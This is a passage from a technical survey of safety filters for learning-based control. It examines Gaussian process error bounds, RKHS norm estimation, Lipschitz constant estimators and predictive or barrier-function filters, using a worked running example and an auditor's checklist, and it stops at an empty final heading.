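The revised paper improves on several of these points. Its pendulum model includes sin α, so the real system belongs to the model class. Its error sets have a stated level of 95 per cent, although that level applies to each point separately. The new test has limits of −90° and 190°, ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 50 steps. With these values, each limit shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size by the end of the plan. The filter allowed only cautious swings with 10 initial data points, but allowed the full swing-up with 18,000.

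Wabersich and Zeilinger also add a statistical check of the finished design. If 99 per cent of simulated runs are safe, 1,656 runs are enough to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the real rate is at least 95 per cent. This conclusion covers one learning policy on a task of fixed length, whereas the theorem covers any controller paired with the filter. The check also assumes that the real parameters come from the distribution used in the simulations.

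### Barrier functions: the error bound as a margin

A filter based on a *control barrier function* does without a plan. The designer supplies a function h that is at least zero in a safe region and negative outside it. The filter then allows only actions for which h falls by no more than a fixed fraction α per step. If the model error is at most D and h has Lipschitz constant L_h, the real value of h at the next step can be lower than the predicted one by L_h·D. The filter therefore requires

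h(f(x, u)) − L_h·D ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

In the running example, let h(x) = 10 − |x|, so L_h = 1. With D = 1 and α = 1, the inequality becomes |1.2x + u| ≤ 9, which is the one-step filter from the first section. With α = 0.5, the filter intervenes earlier. At x = 8, it allows actions up to −1.6 instead of −0.6. The error bound can also vary with the state. At x = 8, the bound 0.1|x| is 0.8, and with α = 1 the filter allows actions up to −0.4. Taking the action −0.4 moves the real system to exactly 10.

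This inequality uses the error bound only at the present state and the action about to be applied, so errors do not accumulate over a plan, and the designer needs neither a contraction rate nor a gradual confidence map. The difficulty is instead in finding h, because at every state where h is at least zero, some permitted action must satisfy the inequality with its margin included. This extends the terminal-set premise to the whole operating region. In the running example, this condition fails if the actuator can deliver only |u| ≤ 2.5, because the lowest prediction from x = 10 is then 9.5. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, call finding a valid function on a large region the main challenge of these methods, especially for nonlinear systems with many states and inputs.

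### What UPSi assumes about neural ensembles

The pendulum models had a few parameters and a known form. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, apply predictive filtering to ensembles of neural networks. Their filter is called UPSi. Each network in the ensemble predicts the next state and the variance of the random noise in the system. Disagreement between the networks' predictions indicates a lack of data. For a single state variable, UPSi calculates

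G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance).

G is close to 1 where the networks' disagreement is small relative to the noise. States and actions with G above a chosen threshold form the *certain set*, and every plan and its tube must stay inside this set.

The main theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. It rests on these assumptions about the certain set and the system:

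- Every network's predicted noise variance is at least as large as the real one, throughout the certain set.
- The ensemble has no bias there, meaning that its expected next state equals the real expected next state.
- The noise is bounded, and the noise scale and the derivatives of the dynamics have Lipschitz constants. Calculating the tube requires the values of all three.

The guarantee depends mostly on the second assumption. Disagreement determines where UPSi may plan but does not widen the tube, which covers only noise and linearization error. The theorem therefore assumes zero error in the expected next state inside the certain set. If five networks all learned the coefficient 1.2 in the running example, they would agree perfectly and G would be 1, but their predictions at x = 10 would be off by 1. The tube would contain the real state only if the predicted noise happened to be large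 enough.

Frauenknecht and colleagues write that a suitable starting value for the variance can enforce the first assumption, and that the second typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. They cite earlier experiments. However, a network with enough capacity to represent the real dynamics may still fail to learn them in training.

Safety at all later times needs further assumptions. One is that the tube of a replanned trajectory always fits inside the old tube. This follows from the construction in linear tube MPC, but here it is an assumption. Another is that refitting never makes the model worse, meaning that the certain set only grows and the noise estimates shrink towards the real values without falling below them.

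The experiments test the theorem and the practical filter separately. For a cart balancing a pole, the calculated tube contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. The researchers took the noise bound and Lipschitz constants as known and assumed that the model stayed within its certain set. For the learning benchmarks (a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables), they used a simpler Gaussian tube with no feedback, set the Lipschitz constant of the certainty measure to zero and softened the constraints. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. Over eight random seeds, UPSi had fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter that did not restrict plans to a certain set, and it performed the tasks about as well as unfiltered learning. The improvement was larger on the cart and pole and the drone than on the pendulum. These results support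 restricting plans to regions where the networks agree, but they do not test whether agreement implies accuracy to within a stated bound.

### An audit procedure

An auditor can start by listing every premise of the exact version of the theorem that the design uses, including unstated ones such as the absence of outside disturbances. The auditor then asks how the designer established each one.

- **Proved:** the designer derived it from stated facts. Do those facts describe the real system or only the model, and do they hold everywhere the plans can go?
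- **Estimated:** the designer calculated it from data under statistical assumptions. What are the assumptions, what is the confidence level, and does it apply at one point or everywhere at once?
- **Tuned:** the designer adjusted a value until tests succeeded. Which controllers, starting states and model errors did the tests include?

A premise that fits none of these is only assumed. The table applies the procedure to the 2018 pendulum test and the UPSi benchmarks.

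| Premise | Pendulum test (Wabersich and Zeilinger) | UPSi benchmarks (Frauenknecht and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set is safe for the real system | Assumed from physical knowledge; provable if gravity and length are known | Estimated, by a convex approximation built from samples |
| Feedback shrinks deviations | Tuned (ρ = 0.99) | Not used |
| Error bound contains the real error | Estimated, with no stated probability | Assumed wherever the networks agree |
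| Error bound or certainty measure changes gradually | Assumed; no constant reported | Constant set to zero |
| Margins are large enough for the error | Tuned by simulation | Approximated by a Gaussian tube |

If the safety argument depends on a tuned premise, the whole guarantee is empirical, even if the designer proved every other premise. The auditor should repeat the procedure after each refit of the model, because refitting changes the error bound, the contraction rate and sometimes the terminal set.

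## Bounding model error with Gaussian processes

Gaussian process regression is an established way to build a confidence map. It fits a function to noisy measurements and calculates how uncertain the fit is at every point. A theorem converts this uncertainty into an error bound, but the designer must supply a number that measures how complicated the unknown function is. That number is very hard to obtain for a real machine.

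### From measurements to an interval

The unknown function is the model error g(x, u). Each recorded step gives one measurement of it.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses this distribution, the *prior*, before seeing any data. Its mean is usually zero. Its covariance is a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values at x and x′ are related. Conditioning the prior on measurements y gives the *posterior*, which has this mean and variance at each point:

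μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

K contains the kernel values between pairs of measured points, k(x) contains those between x and the measured points, and λ is the noise variance used in the fit.

In the running example, the error is 0.1x and depends only on the state. An engineer models it with the kernel exp(−|x − x′|/10) and measures it once, without noise, at x = 5, getting 0.5. At x = 10 the kernel value is e^(−0.5) = 0.61, so the posterior mean is μ = 0.30 and the standard deviation is σ = 0.80. The real error there is 1, which is within two standard deviations of the mean.

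The formula for σ uses the positions of the measurements but not their values. If the real coefficient were 1.5 instead of 1.3, the error would be 0.3x and the engineer would measure an error of 1.5. At x = 10 the mean would rise to 0.91, but σ would still be 0.80. An interval of two standard deviations around the mean would end at 2.50, below the real error of 3.

A safety filter needs an interval that is valid everywhere at once. This is the *uniform bound*:

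|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The prior treats the error function g as a random draw, but a particular machine has one fixed g. The probability in the uniform bound is instead over the measurement noise alone.

### What the scaling factor contains

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss several formulas for β. One that a computer can evaluate directly, for λ up to 1, is

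β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R describes the noise, which must be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in size qualifies. The theorem also requires g to belong to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel k, and B to be an upper bound on the norm of g in that space. The RKHS contains all weighted sums Σαᵢk(x, xᵢ) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is Σαᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), taken over all pairs i and j.

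For the kernel in the example, the squared norm over −10 ≤ x ≤ 10 has an explicit form:

‖g‖² = ½[g(−10)² + g(10)²] + ½∫(10g′(x)² + g(x)²/10) dx.

For g = 0.1x this gives 7/3, so the norm is 1.53. For g = 0.3x the norm is three times as large, 4.58. With exact measurements, β does not need to exceed the norm, so the theorem supports a β of 2 for the first function but not for the second.

The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list norms for three Matérn kernels, a common family that ranges from rough to smooth. The norm of sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1 is 4.5 with the roughest of the three, 21.2 with the next and 64.7 with the smoothest. The function |x|, which has a kink, has norm 1.53 with the roughest and an infinite norm with the other two. A value of B therefore applies only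 to a particular kernel and its settings, and a designer who refits the length scale needs a new B.

Noise can make the interval much wider. If the measurement at x = 5 may be wrong by up to 0.1, then with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives β = 5.2, and the interval at x = 10 becomes μ ± 4.2. This is too wide to be useful for a system whose actuator can deliver only 4. The interval grows this much because the formula multiplies the allowance for noise by σ, which is large at x = 10 because there are no measurements nearby, not because of noise.

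*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects, with one term, roughly Bσ, for the lack of data and another for how far noise can move the fitted mean. In the example, noise of up to 0.1 can move the mean at x = 10 by at most 0.06, and the half-width falls from 4.2 to 1.27. The results also cover correlated and heavier-tailed noise. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight worst-case bound for functions with several outputs, which dynamics models usually have. These results give tighter bounds for the same B, but Teutsch and colleagues still assume that the designer knows B.

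For a dynamics model, "noise" can include random disturbances such as gusts, as well as sensor error. The uniform bound covers only the repeatable part of the model error, so the filter still needs a separate allowance for these disturbances.

### Carrying the intervals through a plan

The interval covers one step from a known state. After that step, the state is known only to lie in some set, so the next prediction must cover every point of the set. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues do this with ellipsoids in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They write the system as x⁺ = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known model and g is its unknown error. Suppose the current ellipsoid has centre p and its farthest point is at distance l from p. For a fixed action, they calculate the next ellipsoid in three steps.

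1. They pass the ellipsoid through the linearization of h at p and shift it by the fitted error μ(p, u).
2. They widen it in each coordinate by βσ(p, u) + L_g·l + ½L_∇h·l². The first term covers the uncertainty in g at the centre. The second covers the change in g between the centre and the edge, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. The third covers the curvature of h, where L_∇h is the Lipschitz constant of its gradient.
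3. They enclose the result in a new ellipsoid.

In the running example, L_g = 0.1 and h is linear, so the third term is zero. If βσ is 0.5 at every step, the radius follows r⁺ = 1.2r + 0.1r + 0.5, which gives successive radii of 0.5, 1.15, 2.00 and 3.09. Each step stretches the existing set and adds a new interval. Growth can be faster in practice, because σ rises when a plan enters a region with few measurements, and each enclosing ellipsoid includes some states that the system cannot reach.

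Koller and colleagues therefore add feedback, as in tube MPC. With a gain of 0.7, the radius follows r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.1r + 0.5 and levels off at 1.25. They also give a version that linearizes μ as well as h and replaces L_g with Lipschitz constants of h's gradient, μ's gradient and σ. The designer can calculate these constants because h, μ and σ are known functions.

They prove that the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the intervals are jointly valid. The proof relies on the same kind of terminal set and backup controller as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filters. Koller and colleagues write that the constraints are only "as reliable as our statistical model", and that reliability depends on β.

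### A constant in place of the theorem

Fiedler and colleagues found that implementations commonly set β to a constant, and they cite papers that use 2, 3 and 4. They also report that Koller and colleagues, among others, rely on heuristics in their implementations. A constant may work well, but the theorem then no longer supports the interval or the guarantee built on it.

Their experiments concern *safe Bayesian optimization*, not safety filters. Such an algorithm searches for the input that maximises an unknown function while trying only inputs whose value stays above a safety threshold. Engineers use it to tune controllers on real machines, where a bad setting could cause damage. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, uses the same interval μ ± βσ to calculate which inputs are safe.

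The same bound applies to dynamics models because it is a result about regression. It requires a fixed function, noisy measurements, a kernel, B and R, and the function can be either a controller's performance or one coordinate of a model's error. An invalid interval can lead to an unsafe trial in SafeOpt, whereas in a predictive filter it makes the tube too narrow. Because the consequences differ, the failure rates below do not predict how often a filter would fail.

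In the first experiment, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each, and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the whole function. The interval missed part of the function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so a value of β that works for one function can fail on most data sets for another. The test is demanding because the measurements covered only a quarter of the range checked, but a uniform bound has to hold even where there are no data.

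They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, which again had norm 10. In the settings with a stated B, they used the theorem's formula with δ = 0.01.

| Setting | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
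| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

With β = 2, the worst function had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, while the average across functions was about one run in 25. The theorem's limit of 1 per cent applies to every function, so an auditor who checks only the average could miss a violation. In the row for B = 2.5, the overall rate was 0.859 per cent, but the worst function exceeded the limit thirteenfold.

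The last two rows show that caution limits exploration. With the correct B, no run was unsafe, but the algorithm could not begin to explore in almost a third of runs. Doubling B raised this share to two thirds. A safety filter with an inflated B would similarly find fewer valid plans and intervene more often.

A wrong kernel setting also caused failures. When the fitted length scale was four times the real one, Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. The worst function's rate cannot be lower than the overall rate, so at least one figure must be wrong, though both are far above 1 per cent.

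### Why engineering knowledge does not give B

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm, looking for one that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Some express the norm as a limit of calculations on finite sets of points, which give only lower bounds. Others express it as a weighted sum of coefficients or as an integral that penalises high frequencies. These descriptions help mathematicians reason about the norm, but the researchers know of no realistic, non-trivial case in which anyone has used them to derive an upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) present the same objection to control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, and propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound instead of an RKHS norm bound.

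The running example is one of the trivial cases. If an engineer knows that the error is at most 1 and its slope at most 0.1, the integral formula gives a norm of at most √3, about 1.73. The calculation works because the example has one input and a rough kernel. For the class of kernels that Wenzel and colleagues study, the norm measures smoothness of an order greater than half the number of inputs. A drone model with 12 state variables and 4 actions has 16 inputs, so the norm would involve derivatives of order greater than eight. Engineers may know how quickly a drone's drag changes with speed, but they do not know derivatives of such high order.

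Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem either. It reduces performance, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that, without a numerical reference, it is unclear what would count as large.

Papers on learned control still depend on B. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes that B is known for every component of the dynamics. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as "an open problem". It mentions multiplying the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor as one practical option. The fitted function has the smallest norm of any function that passes through the data, so its norm cannot exceed the true function's norm. After the single exact measurement in the running example, the fitted norm is 0.5 and the safety factor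 would have to be at least 3.06, but this minimum cannot be determined from the measurement.

### Estimating the norm from data

Since data alone give only a lower bound on the norm, any method that estimates an upper bound must add an assumption.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and have known norms. A neural network proposes a value for B, and the algorithm checks that this value exceeds the average of those norms by a statistical margin. The paper's theorem states that B is then valid with a chosen probability. The new assumption is that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the real function.

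Whether this is true depends on how the designer generates the functions, especially on the range of the random coefficients. In an example where the real norm was 1, the check required B to exceed 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate the assumption, particularly those with a very large norm when measurements are few. They tuned a real pendulum's controller without a failure, but left proving that the whole algorithm is safe to later work.

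Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give that proof under a different assumption. They assume that the real function's norm is an independent draw from the distribution that produced the random functions' norms. If so, a value near the top of 1,000 random norms will probably exceed the real one. With their settings, B is large enough with probability 0.9, and if it is, the interval is valid with probability 0.99. The safety guarantee therefore holds with probability of about 0.89. That figure itself holds only with 99 per cent confidence, because the random sample may be unrepresentative.

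The method underestimated the norm for two of 200 test functions, well within the permitted 10 per cent. However, the researchers built the test functions from random kernel sums, much as the method builds its own. The test shows that the method works when the assumption is roughly true, but it gives little evidence of whether a machine's error function resembles a random kernel sum. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function and that they are "essentially" in a Bayesian setting.

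Fiedler and Tokmak, who were on opposite sides of this exchange, later worked with Wenzel on the 2026 method. It measures the function on finer and finer grids and tracks the norm of the fitted function, which rises towards the true norm. For certain kernels, theory gives the form of this curve in the limit, so they fit the curve and extrapolate. For sin(2πx) with the smoothest of the three kernels, their upper estimate was 65.03 and the true norm was 64.69. They write that the upper estimate always exceeded the true norm where they knew it, but one entry in their table is slightly below it, at 4.49873 against 4.49880. The gap is negligible, but it shows that the method gives an estimate and not a certified bound. They call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because a result about the limit doesn't guarantee anything about a finite grid.

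The new assumptions are that the function is smoother than the kernel requires and that the designer can measure it anywhere, safely and without noise. These suit a function that already exists in software, such as the MPC controller approximated in the control example, which a computer can evaluate at any state. They are much harder to meet for the unknown error of a physical machine, because measurements are noisy and the grid may include states that the filter has to avoid. The method also needs a dense grid, which limits it to functions with few inputs.

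### A prior in place of B

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, do without B entirely. They assume that the unknown function really is a random draw from the prior and that the noise is normally distributed. At a single point, the posterior then gives the exact probability of any error. To cover a whole region, they place a grid over it, make the interval wide enough to hold at all grid points together, and add a term for what can happen between them:

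|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) · σ(x) + γ.

M is the number of grid points. The term γ depends on the grid spacing and on how fast g, μ and σ can change. A fine grid can make γ very small while increasing the first term only slightly, because that term depends on M only through a logarithm. Over the running example's range of 20, a grid spacing of 0.01 and δ = 0.01 give a factor of 4.9 in front of σ, and a grid ten times finer raises it to 5.4. The calculation needs a Lipschitz constant for g. If the kernel is sufficiently smooth, the prior implies one that holds with high probability.

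Lederer and colleagues argue that their assumption is weaker in an important respect. With the squared exponential kernel, a very common choice, the RKHS contains only extremely smooth functions, while draws from the prior can come close to any continuous function. A designer can also calculate every quantity in their bound.

Fiedler and colleagues reply that the approach does not suit a setting with one fixed, unknown function. Under Lederer and colleagues' assumption, the probability 1 − δ is taken over the choice of function as well as the noise. If a manufacturer's machines varied as the prior describes, the interval would be valid for at least 99 per cent of them when δ = 0.01. But for any particular machine, it could be wrong every time the engineer collected new data. The guarantee now depends on the designer's choice of prior, as it previously depended on B. In the running example,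 the prior gives the error at x = 10 a standard deviation of 1. An error of 3 there would be three standard deviations from the mean, so such machines would be rare under the prior that the theorem uses, even if the factory often made them.

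## Lipschitz constants and how they are estimated

An engineer who cannot bound the RKHS norm of the model error may still know how fast that error can change. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function g over a domain if

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for every pair of points a and b in the domain.

Any larger number also satisfies this condition, so a filter that uses an overestimate keeps its guarantee but is more cautious. An underestimate can invalidate the guarantee. In the running example, the model error 0.1x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1.

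### Three uses

The most direct use of a Lipschitz constant L is to bound the error at an unsampled point by taking the error measured at the nearest sample and adding L times the distance between the two points. Knuth and colleagues bound the error over a whole domain by taking the largest error at any training point and adding L times the *dispersion*, the greatest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest sample. In their one-dimensional illustration, the largest training error is 0.116, L is 0.192 and the dispersion is 0.363, which gives a bound of 0.186.

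*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) also uses the sign of each measurement. Each sample then gives an upper and a lower limit at any new point, and the function must lie between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. In the running example, suppose exact measurements give errors of 0.5 at x = 5 and −0.5 at x = −5. With L = 0.1, the error at x = 0 must be exactly zero, because only a straight line can join the two measurements without exceeding that slope. With a more cautious L of 0.2, it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

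A Lipschitz constant also limits how fast a tube grows over several steps, so the effect of an overestimate compounds. In the running example without feedback, raising the constant from 1.2 to 1.3 widens the margin after seven steps from 12.9 to 17.6.

The third use is to bound the slope of a safety function, as the barrier-function filter did when it multiplied the error bound by L_h. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to controller tuning. The constraint function, which could be a robot's distance from an obstacle, must stay above zero. If tests show that it is at least 0.6 for one controller setting, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting, then every setting within 0.3 of that one is also safe. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the algorithm explored a similar safe region to SafeOpt with much less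 computation.

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) uses Lipschitz continuity to avoid planning during operation. Predictive control computes safe actions for the training states in advance, and the filter interpolates between these actions. The guarantee covers only states near the training states.

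### Known and unknown functions

A trained network is a known function, so its Lipschitz constant can in principle be calculated. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector is easy to compute. If the activation functions never increase the distance between two inputs, the product of these factors is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. This product is often far too large, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. The exact constant is computationally hard to find. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the many methods between the simple product and the exact calculation.

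Knuth and colleagues found that a method for calculating tight bounds did not scale to their networks, which had up to 4,000 units in a single hidden layer. They therefore estimated the constants of the network's two parts by sampling, as they did for the model error. Each of the three estimates is meant to be large enough with probability 0.975, so the guarantee holds with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93. If they had calculated bounds from the weights, only the estimate for the model error would have been uncertain.

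The real system has no weights to inspect, so its Lipschitz constant is unknown. The constant of the model error, which is the difference between the real system and the model, is unknown for the same reason. Adding the constants of the system and the model gives a valid bound on the error's constant, but the bound is usually too loose to be useful. In the running example, the sum is 1.3 + 1.2 = 2.5, which is 25 times the real value of 0.1, because the two slopes nearly cancel when subtracted.

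A designer can calculate the Lipschitz constants used for tube growth and barrier functions, because the model and h are both known. Extending measured errors to new points requires the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function, as does Baumann and colleagues' constraint, so that constant has to be assumed or estimated.

### The largest observed slope

The obvious estimate of a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two samples. Without noise, this estimate cannot exceed the true constant, which is the upper limit of the slope over all pairs of points, including those not sampled. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha et al., 2019) gives the example of 1.5 sin(q), whose steepest slope is 1.5, at q = 0. Samples at −1 and 1 would give an estimate of 1.26.

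The shortfall can be much larger. Suppose an engineer measures the error in the running example at every whole number from −10 to 10 and finds exactly 0.1x, so every observed slope is 0.1. Suppose the real error also has a narrow spike added to this line, which rises from zero at x = 7.4 to 1 at x = 7.5 and returns to zero at x = 7.6. The real error matches all 21 measurements, but its Lipschitz constant is 10.1. At x = 7.5, a filter that uses the bound |w| ≤ 1 allows the action u = 0 because the predicted next state is 9. The real error there is 1.75, so the system moves to 10.75.

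No method of processing these 21 measurements can detect the spike, because the data are the same with or without it. More generally, Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that data alone cannot give an upper bound on the constant unless every point has been sampled. A safety factor does not solve the problem either, because it would have to be at least 101 in this example, and that cannot be inferred from the measurements. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid a classical estimator that uses such a factor because it is provably unreliable.

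Random sampling would probably find this spike eventually. It occupies 1 per cent of the range, so 100 random samples would miss it about 37 per cent of the time. In ten dimensions, a spike could span a fifth of the range in every direction and still occupy only one ten-millionth of the volume, so a million random samples would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

### Estimators that go further

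Noise can make the largest slope too high. If each measurement may be wrong by 0.1 and two samples are 0.01 apart, noise alone can produce a slope of 20. Jin and colleagues correct for this by making every slope as shallow as the noise allows:

(|y − y′| − 2e) / (‖s − s′‖ + 2d)

Here y and y′ are the measured outputs at the measured inputs s and s′, and e and d are the largest possible errors in an output and an input. The estimate is the largest such value over all pairs, or zero if they are all negative. If the noise bounds are correct, the estimate is again at most the real constant. The published formula subtracts only the measurement noise, but the system in the paper also has random disturbances, so an auditor should check that e covers both.

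Jin and colleagues add a statistical guarantee. With 461 independent random pairs, one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs are steeper than the estimate. They conclude that the estimate is probably close to the real constant, but the guarantee does not limit how steep those steeper pairs are, and they would include the spike.

When noise is normally distributed, Keslin uses a hypothesis test to check whether any function with a given candidate constant could plausibly have produced the measurements. The smallest candidate that passes is a lower confidence bound, and Keslin proves that it approaches the real constant as samples accumulate. Lowering the confidence level raises the bound and makes an overestimate more likely, but it doesn't limit how far the bound may still fall below the real constant.

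Knuth and colleagues try to infer the maximum slope from the distribution of large slopes. They draw many batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch. According to extreme-value theory, if the distribution of these maxima converges as the batches grow, its limit must take one of three forms. One of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end, which in this case is the Lipschitz constant. They fit this distribution, check it with a goodness-of-fit test and add a margin of 1.96 standard errors to the estimated upper end.

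They tested the method on two simulated robots. For a quadrotor with six states and six inputs, the fit gave 0.205 plus a margin of 0.011, for an error bound of 0.134. The quadrotor hit no obstacles in 500 planned flights. For a seven-joint arm that had to reach around a table, the fit gave 0.156 plus 0.010, for an error bound of 0.111. The arm's largest deviation from the plan in 20 runs was 0.107. The feedback in these tests is designed to return the robot to the plan in a single step, so each deviation equals the model error at that step. The arm runs therefore tested the bound directly, but only along 20 paths, and the largest error was within 4 per cent of it.

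The probability of 0.975 is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. Passing the goodness-of-fit test shows only that the recorded maxima are compatible with the fitted curve, and they would be compatible even if every batch had missed a spike. The method also needs deterministic dynamics and independent samples. The arm's data came from an expert's trajectories and random variations around them, not from the uniform sampling that the algorithm specifies.

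Chakrabarty and colleagues use *kernel density estimation* to estimate the distribution of slopes without assuming its form. They place a small smooth bump at each observed slope, add the bumps together, and take as their estimate the largest slope at which the total is still above a chosen cutoff. This estimate can exceed the largest observed slope, but mainly because of the bumps' width, which the designer chooses. They assume that the function reaches its steepest slope somewhere within the region spanned by the samples. This assumption is necessary but does not guarantee a good estimate. It holds for the spike at 7.5, which lies well inside the sampled range, yet the estimate is still close to 0.1.

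According to *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023), few existing estimators have any convergence guarantee. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) derives the minimum number of samples needed to estimate the constant, with and without noise. It also proposes a least-squares regression estimator whose sample requirement is within a constant factor of the minimum when there is no noise or the noise is Gaussian. The estimator converges to the true constant and has finite-sample guarantees. Because a function can have a narrow spike between samples, any such finite-sample guarantee has to limit how abruptly the function's slope can change, and an auditor would need to check that this limit holds.

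| Estimator | What must also be true for the result to serve as an upper bound |
|---|---|
| Largest observed slope | Some pair of samples is as steep as the function ever gets, or a known factor covers the shortfall |
| Noise-corrected slope (Jin and colleagues) | The same, and the noise bounds are correct |
| Lower confidence bound (Keslin) | A known limit on the remaining shortfall |
| Extreme-value fit (Knuth and colleagues) | Batches are large enough to follow the limiting distribution; dynamics are deterministic; samples are independent |
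| Kernel density estimate (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Samples span the steepest region and are dense enough to reveal it; the cutoff and bump width suit the data |
| Least-squares regression (Huang and colleagues) | The slope changes gradually enough for the available samples |

### How many samples a bound needs

Even a known Lipschitz constant is useful only if there are samples close to every point where the filter may plan. Suppose all inputs range from 0 to 1, L = 1, and the designer allows the error to grow by at most 0.05 between a sample and any point near it. Every point must then be within 0.05 of a sample. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm), each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Covering the unit cube therefore takes 10 samples along each axis, or 10^d in d dimensions, which is 1,000 in three dimensions and 10^10 in ten. No arrangement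 can use fewer, because each small cube has only 1/10^d of the volume.

At 1,000 measurements per second, 10^10 samples would take about 116 days. For the 16-input drone model of the previous section, collecting 10^16 samples would take over 300,000 years.

The count depends just as strongly on L. With L = 0.2, two cubes along each axis are enough, giving 1,024 samples in ten dimensions. With L = 0.1, a single sample at the centre covers the whole cube in any number of dimensions. This is why it helps to apply the bound to the model error rather than the whole dynamics, because a model that captures most of the real system's slope leaves an error that changes slowly. Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor model has 12 inputs, so its nine million training points amount to fewer than four per axis. Their error bound is still small because the estimated L is about 0.2 and the data cover a small region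 near hovering flight.

Choosing the samples adaptively also helps. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function f and certify it to accuracy ε. They show that under a weak condition on the domain the number is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

Regions where the function is far below its maximum contribute little to this integral. An engineer who wants to certify the largest model error can therefore sample sparsely where the error is clearly small. Where the error is close to its maximum, the number of samples needed still grows as (1/ε)^d.

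Assuming more smoothness can in principle reduce the number of samples needed, since a function with bounded higher derivatives is predictable over longer distances. However, *How Many Samples Are Needed to Leverage Smoothness?* (Cabannes and Vigogna, 2023) points out that estimating those derivatives seems to require many samples close to one another, which is hard to achieve when there are few data relative to the number of input variables.

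### Impacts and friction

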